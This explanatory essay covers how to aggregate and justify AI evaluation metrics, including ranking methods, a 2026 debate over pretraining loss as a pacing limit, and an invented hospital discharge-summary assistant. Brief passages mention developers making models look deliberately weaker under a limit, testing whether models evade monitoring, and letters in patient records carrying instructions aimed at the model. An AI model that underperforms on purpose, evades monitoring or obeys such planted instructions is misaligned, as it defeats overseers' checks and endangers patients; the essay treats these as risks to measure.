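HELM Lite uses mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. This makes it possible to combine scores in different units, since a task scored from 0 to 1 counts as much as one scored from 0 to 100.

The drawback is that a model's position can depend on which other models are in the comparison. In this invented example, A beats B on two of three tasks:

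| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 60 | 78.3 | 0.67 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 75 | 76.7 | 0.78 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 65 | 60.0 | 0.44 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 62 | 54.0 | 0.11 |

With only A and B on the list, A leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Adding the weak models C and D puts B ahead by 0.78 to 0.67, though neither A nor B has changed. This happens because the method uses each model's place on a task and ignores the size of the score differences. A beats B by one place on each of the first two tasks, but C and D both come between B and A on the third, so B wins that task by three places. A developer could exploit this by submitting a few poor models that happen to be good at the right task.

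The average score still favours A, and adding models can't change that. But averaging requires scores in comparable units. A common way to get them is to rescale each task so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which makes the result depend on the other models again. B wins by 0.82 to 0.67 when all four models are included, but A wins by 0.67 to 0.33 when only A and B are.

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, shows that no clever formula can fix this completely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the central result in 1950. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always produce an overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

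- If every voter prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how the voters order A and B.
- No single voter always decides the outcome.

For benchmarks, the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Mean win rate violates the second condition. Comparing each pair of models by majority vote satisfies it but may not produce a ranking. For example, if three tasks rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three tasks.

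Adding a model to a benchmark can reverse the order of two others on mean win rate only if the tasks disagree about which of the two is better. If A beats B on every task, A also beats every model that B beats, so no newcomer can put B ahead. When all tasks rank the models the same way, the ranking is therefore perfectly stable, but the extra tasks add no information about the order. More varied tasks add more information but also leave more room for reversals. Zhang and Hardt analysed trade-offs of this kind in a 2024 paper.

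Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, take a different approach. They treat each test question as a voter and assume that the votes are noisy evidence of a true order. Each model gets a strength γ, and the chance that A does better than B on a question is

P(A beats B) = γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B)

Models are ranked by the strengths that best fit the results, which works even if different models answered different questions. On several existing benchmarks, the rankings stayed close to those from average scores even with 95% of the results missing, which could make testing up to 20 times cheaper.

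In the formula, the odds between A and B don't depend on any other model, which Ghosh and colleagues list as one of the method's advantages. But the method estimates the models' strengths from all the results together, so these do depend on the other models. If we fit it to the three tasks above, A leads when only A and B are included, and B leads once C and D are added. The reversal is reasonable if losing to two weak models is evidence that A is weaker than it seemed, but not if task 3 simply tests something different from the other two.

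### Perplexity as a single yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about whether one number could be enough to decide when to slow down AI development. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

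Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on internal code the models had not trained on. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

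Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own curve, and then gave three objections to using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss measures only the initial training on text, and misses what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used:

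| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to Kaplan, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". It is therefore poorly suited to limiting how capable models become.

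According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also objects that developers could easily cheat. Developers try to make their models look better on ordinary benchmarks, but under a limit they would want them to look worse. A change in training methods could raise the loss without weakening the model. The remaining objection is that a limit on initial training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

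Comparing different companies' losses would also be difficult. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. If one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 900. A model with the same total loss over 900 tokens would have an average of 1.00, so it would look worse even though it predicts the passage equally well. Dividing total loss by the length of the text in bytes would correct for the difference in tokens, but not for different test data. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

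Kaplan's capability scores also have weaknesses. They come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general index described earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models score higher if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks are rated more difficult if capable models do badly on them, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. But Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where assumptions in the statistical model determine the size of each step. The scores are good evidence that o3 is more capable than GPT-4o, but the exact gap of 22 points does not mean much.

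A capability score adds information that loss alone doesn't provide, since three OpenAI models with nearly the same loss differed widely in capability. Kaplan wants to track capability along with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also allowed for other measurements, so the two differ mainly on how heavily to weigh loss. Kaplan seems right that loss shouldn't be the only limit.

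### One number, several minimums or a profile

A single score is appropriate when someone has to rank models for a known purpose and can say how much of one quality they would trade for another. It also works when the measures largely agree, since reasonable weights will then give similar rankings. An index of general capability is useful for tracking progress over years, which doesn't require distinguishing between closely matched models.

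Setting a minimum for each measure is better when strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. No amount of accuracy compensates for a chatbot that gives instructions for making a nerve agent. If a company requires models to refuse at least 99% of a set of harmful requests, model A from the earlier example fails with 97%, and B's lower accuracy no longer counts against it. By the same reasoning, an agreement to slow development would work better with several limits than with one, because a developer would have to stay within all of them.

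Minimums have drawbacks, though. A model that refuses 98.9% of 1,000 requests fails and one that refuses 99.0% passes, although the difference is well within the margin of error. Each extra minimum also adds another chance to fail by bad luck. If a good model has a 95% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests, it has only a 77% chance of passing them all. Minimums also don't distinguish between the models that pass, so the company still has to rank those.

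A profile, which lists every score separately, suits published results because readers have different uses for the models and can apply their own weights or minimums. It rarely produces a clear winner. If seven measures were unrelated, one of two evenly matched models would beat the other on all seven in only one of 64 comparisons on average. Publishers who also want an overall ranking can let readers change the weights and see whether the order changes. Readers can ignore the choice of weights if model A leads model B under every plausible set, but otherwise they have to decide which measures matter most to them.

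## How to choose a set of measures and defend it

Which measures matter depends on what someone will do with the results. An evaluator can work from the decision to the measures in eight steps:

1. Name the decision and who will make it.
2. State the claims that must be true for the decision to be right.
3. List the ways each claim could be false.
4. For each claim, choose a measure that would reveal those failures.
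5. Show evidence that the measure works.
6. Set pass levels before testing.
7. Report every result with its uncertainty.
8. Say which measures are missing, and why.

Much of this overlaps with Bean and colleagues' advice to people who build benchmarks. But a benchmark builder starts from a concept such as reasoning, while the evaluator here starts from a decision that somebody has to make. A measure therefore belongs in the set only if some plausible result would change that decision.

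### An invented hospital

When a patient goes home, a hospital doctor writes a discharge summary telling the family doctor what happened, which medicines the patient now takes and what should happen next. Suppose a hospital has tried out an AI assistant on one ward that drafts these summaries from the patient's record. A doctor checks, corrects and signs each draft. The medical director must decide whether to extend the assistant to the whole hospital.

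For that to be the right decision, the drafts should be about as complete as doctors' own summaries and very rarely contain a dangerous error. The assistant also has to handle long and complicated stays, doctors have to catch its mistakes, and the whole process has to save time.

Published studies show some of the ways these claims fail. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, researchers generated 25 summaries in German and found an average of 2.84 mistakes in each. A third of the summaries gave the wrong age, because the model had to work it out from two dates. The researchers could suggest having software calculate the age beforehand only because they had sorted the mistakes by type. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) also recorded errors by type and by section of the summary for 100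 emergency visits. The models they used are now old, but the method is still useful.

Word overlap with the doctor's own summary is a poor measure here, although it is easy to compute. If the doctor wrote "Patient should take 5 mg of warfarin daily" and the draft has 50 mg, seven of the eight words match and F1 is 0.875, even though the draft gives ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner. The hospital therefore asks clinicians to look for omissions and errors directly.

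Omissions and hallucinations need definitions. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines an omission as a missing fact from the reference text that is needed for safe care, and a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor implies. The researchers didn't estimate how common either was, because such errors are hard to label reliably. So the hospital has two clinicians read each summary and reports how often they agree. It also plants known errors in some old summaries to see how many the clinicians find. Suppose they find 80% of the dangerous errors.

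### What counts as a pass

A Dutch academic hospital ran a comparison of this kind in April 2025. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which version a doctor had written. The generated versions were less complete (a median of 4.5 out of 5, against 5), about equally correct and more concise. Total scores did not differ (a median of 14 for both), but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the generated ones. A hospital that set a pass level only for the total score would have missed this difference in trust.

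"No significant difference" would also be a bad pass level, because a study as small as 20 discharges would rarely find one and so would almost always pass. It is better to name the largest difference the hospital would accept, say five extra summaries with an important omission per 100, and require the 95% interval to exclude anything worse.

The sample size follows from that. Suppose one in ten summaries of each kind has an important omission, and omissions in the two versions are independent. Exactly one version will then have an omission in 18% of discharges, and with 600 discharges the standard error of the difference is √(0.18/600), or about 1.7 points. An assistant that is truly as good as the doctors would have about an 82% chance of passing with 600 discharges, but only a 53% chance with 300.

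### The rule of three

Dangerous errors need a different calculation, because the hospital hopes to find none. If each draft independently has probability p of containing one, the chance that n drafts contain none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

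Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 clean drafts. In the Dutch study, reviewers rejected nine of the 292 generated summaries, or 3.1%. Even if they had rejected none, 292 summaries would only have been enough to put the true rejection rate below about 1%.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice 80%, the hospital needs 3/(0.8 × 0.001), or 3,750 drafts. The rule also assumes that errors are independent. If the assistant misreads one laboratory's reports, every patient tested there is at risk, and thousands of drafts from wards that never use that laboratory would not reveal the problem. The drafts should therefore come from past records across the whole hospital, not just the trial ward.

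Good systems can also fail a zero-error rule. An assistant with a true rate of one dangerous error in 10,000 drafts would fail about a quarter of the time. The hospital could allow one error, but it would then need about 58% more drafts for the same confidence.

Here is the full plan:

| Claim | Measure | Sample size | Pass level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts are about as complete as doctors' own summaries | Share with an important omission, according to clinicians who don't know which version they are reading | 600 discharges, both versions | 95% interval excludes more than 5 extra per 100 | Reviewers may recognize the assistant's style |
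| Drafts very rarely contain a dangerous error | Wrong drug, dose, allergy or diagnosis, checked against the record | 3,750 drafts | None found | Errors that share a cause |
| The assistant copes with long stays | Omission rate for the longer half of stays minus the rate for the shorter half | The same 600 drafts | 95% interval excludes a gap of more than 10 points | Says little about smaller groups of patients |
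| Doctors catch dangerous errors before signing | Share of planted errors that doctors correct in mock discharges | 200 errors, 50 doctors | Lower end of 95% interval is at least 80% | Doctors are probably more careful in a test |
| The assistant saves time | Minutes from opening the record to signing, with use of the assistant assigned at random | 400 discharges | Lower end of 95% interval is at least 2 minutes saved | Doctors may save time by checking less |

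The assistant has to pass every row, because saving time doesn't make up for a wrong dose. The last two rows have to be read together, because a doctor who signs without reading would score very well on time saved.

### What the hospital leaves out

The hospital does not measure toxicity. The assistant restates medical records and a doctor reads each draft first, so the score would almost certainly be close to zero and would not affect the decision. Demeaning language, such as calling a patient in pain "drug-seeking", is a related harm that does matter. A toxicity classifier built for online comments would probably give that phrase a low score, so the hospital instead adds a question about demeaning language to the reviewers' form.

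The hospital also leaves out medical exam scores. They may have helped it draw up a shortlist of assistants, but the director can't use them to judge whether this one works on the hospital's own records. The hospital tests only one wording of the prompt because its software always sends the same prompt.

The hospital has good reason to skip ordinary jailbreak tests, because only staff can use the assistant. But patient records include letters from outside the hospital, and a letter could contain instructions aimed at the model. The hospital should either test for this or list it as an untested risk.

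### What each view would change

On the accuracy-ranking view, the table should rank several assistants. The hospital would adapt each one to its records in the same way, test them all on the same 600 discharges and pick the one with the fewest omissions. The ranking should hold fairly well in other wards, even if the omission rates don't. Evidence about the reviewers would matter less, because omissions they miss at random don't change the ranking. This is a sensible way to choose a supplier, but the table still needs the row on dangerous errors, since the best of several assistants may be unsafe.

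Someone who holds the many-measures view would add rows and measure as many of them as possible on the same discharges, so that the hospital could see whether the drafts that save the most time also have the most omissions. New rows might cover cost per summary, differences between patient groups, and calibration, meaning whether statements the assistant marks as uncertain are wrong more often. Toxicity might return, since scoring existing text takes little work. But 600 discharges are too few to measure small groups precisely. A group that makes up 5% of patients would supply only 30 of them, and an omission rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

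The table is already close to the claim-first view, but someone who holds that view would question its definitions, because hospital doctors decide which omissions are important, while family doctors have to act on the summaries. The most valuable addition would probably be a row for a test in which family doctors read a summary and then write down the patient's medicines and next appointments. If they make more mistakes with the assistant's summaries, those summaries are worse, however complete the hospital's reviewers think they are.

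### What official guidance requires

NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and preliminary. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), evaluators should record what they are trying to measure, how they will use the results, and whether each benchmark measures the intended quality directly or only by proxy. They should also report uncertainty and avoid claims broader than the test supports. Evaluators would thus defend a benchmark mainly by showing that it fits its purpose.

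According to the draft, automated benchmarks work less well for subjective tasks and tasks that involve people, and most of the hospital's table covers such tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) suggests that claims should also state whether a person checks the system's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone.

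NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment until October 6, introduces a method for building a custom assessment from an organization's own objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights lists its four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. Under this framework, an organization chooses what to measure only after it has set out its objectives.

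*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most explicit in asking evaluators to justify their measures. This guidance from nine countries and the European Union builds on AI 800-2. It says evaluators should give "a clear rationale for the choice of tasks and metrics" that connects to their definition of what they are measuring. They should justify automated grading separately, because it tempts people to measure whatever a machine can score, and should check any automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capability, and leaves out attacks, studies with users and the interpretation of results.

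The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to far fewer organizations. Its drafters assumed that the safety chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, so it would not cover a hospital. Companies may show that they comply with the law in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

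The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the copy of its text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under the Code's glossary, a company can demonstrate internal validity with large enough samples, for example, and external validity by documenting how the test differs from real use. Companies must define measurable levels of risk and justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. They must also describe how they scored each relevant evaluation and supply at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs.

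The Code therefore requires companies to justify their conclusion, but not each metric separately. A company could satisfy much of it with a strong overall argument built on a weak measure, although the validity requirements should make that harder. Companies must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, a requirement well worth copying. For the hospital, these conditions would include a change in how it stores records or a new version of the model.

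International standards currently help more with vocabulary than with choosing metrics. According to researchers at Princeton University, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 calls something reliable if it does what is required of it, without failing, for a set period under set conditions. This definition doesn't favor any metric, but applying it requires first stating what the system must do. NIST has outlined a proposed standard for AI testing in which objectives lead to requirements, and requirements to methods.

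*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) gives benchmark developers 46 criteria and assesses 24 benchmarks against them. A benchmark earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and an average of 10 is reasonably good. MMLU scored 5.5, the lowest of the 24, and GPQA scored 11.0. Fourteen of the benchmarks had neither repeated runs nor any estimate of uncertainty.

One criterion is that benchmark makers explain how their metric is interpretable, meaningful and standard for the task. The first two are good reasons to choose a metric, but the third is weaker. Word overlap is a standard metric for summaries, and it would give a high score to the summary with the tenfold overdose. Reuel and colleagues also say that their framework sets a minimum standard and can't establish that a benchmark suits a particular use. Someone choosing measures can use it to rule out badly made benchmarks,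 but still has to judge whether the remaining ones suit their purpose.

### Reasons written after the fact

An evaluator could, without being dishonest, run the tests, see which results look good and then write a justification for those measures. In its ARIA pilot, NIST matched test items to the concept it wanted to measure only after the testing. It plans to match them while designing the items in future.

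Changing a test after seeing the results can weaken it, even if the change looks reasonable. Suppose the hospital's plan requires 3,000 clean drafts, and its reviewers, who catch every error, find one dangerous one. A plan that allowed one error from the start would have required about 4,740 drafts, so the hospital tests 1,740 more and passes the assistant if they are all clean. An assistant with an error rate exactly at the 0.1% limit can now pass with either no errors in the first 3,000 drafts or one error there and none in the next 1,740. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

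An evaluator can make later changes to the plan visible by writing down the measures, sample sizes, pass levels and any rule for extending the test, and giving a dated copy to someone outside the project before testing starts. Readers can then ask about any changes. This doesn't stop someone from running private trials first and then writing a plan that is sure to succeed. An outside evaluator with new test cases is better protection against that.

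Timing matters less for evidence that a measure works than for pass levels. If reviewers found 80% of planted errors, that is true whether the hospital explained its choice of reviewers before or after the test. But almost any result can look acceptable to someone who has already seen it, so a pass level set after the test is harder to trust.

### Published metrics and gaming

A supplier that knows the hospital counts omissions can make the assistant include every fact in the record. Omissions would fall, but the summaries would be long and family doctors might miss the important parts. Measuring length or reading time would expose this. The Dutch researchers had reason to score conciseness as well as completeness, and a hospital that publishes its criteria has even more reason to do so.

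The hospital should publish its definitions and pass levels so that people can object to bad ones. It can keep the test records private and use new ones each time it tests. NIST's July 2026 programme takes a similar approach. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will start with large models that handle both images and text. NIST will keep the test data hidden but publish each model's results with the task, the metric and the uncertainty (NIST, 2026). Hidden records prevent a supplier from memorizing answers but don't prevent overlong summaries, so the hospital needs both precautions.

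BetterBench can be gamed as well. All its criteria have equal weight, so a benchmark maker could raise its score by meeting the easy ones, such as listing a contact person. Reuel and colleagues reply that such a benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That is a fair defence when meeting each criterion is an improvement in itself, but it doesn't work for a proxy like the omission count, which a supplier can improve while making the summaries worse.

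### What a small team can afford

Checking 3,750 drafts at ten minutes each would take one clinician 625 hours, and the hospital wants two clinicians to check each draft. Many hospitals couldn't spare that much time, and most small companies couldn't pay for it.

A smaller test may be enough for this decision, because only errors that remain in signed summaries put patients at risk. If doctors catch at least 80% of dangerous errors, a rate of 0.5% in drafts falls to 0.1% or less after signing. Showing that the draft rate is below 0.5% takes about 750 drafts in which reviewers find no dangerous errors, allowing for reviewers who miss a fifth of them. The hospital is already reading 600. However, this test relies on the doctors staying vigilant. If they catch only half of the errors once they are used to the system, the rate in signed summaries could be 0.25%. Doctors and reviewers may also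 overlook the same errors, in which case neither test would reveal them.

A small team can also make a smaller decision that needs less evidence. If reviewers find no dangerous errors in 300 drafts, and assuming they miss none, the team can say that the rate of such errors is probably below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%. That might justify extending the assistant to one more ward with close monitoring, and the new ward would supply more cases.

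Official guidance makes some allowance for smaller organizations. The EU Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports, and NIST says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organizations with limited time, expertise or resources. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether lower-compute versions of evaluations count as good practice. Most of the procedure is inexpensive anyway. Naming the decision, stating the claims and listing how they could fail might take a few people an afternoon, and this often saves money by showing which tests the team doesn't need to run.
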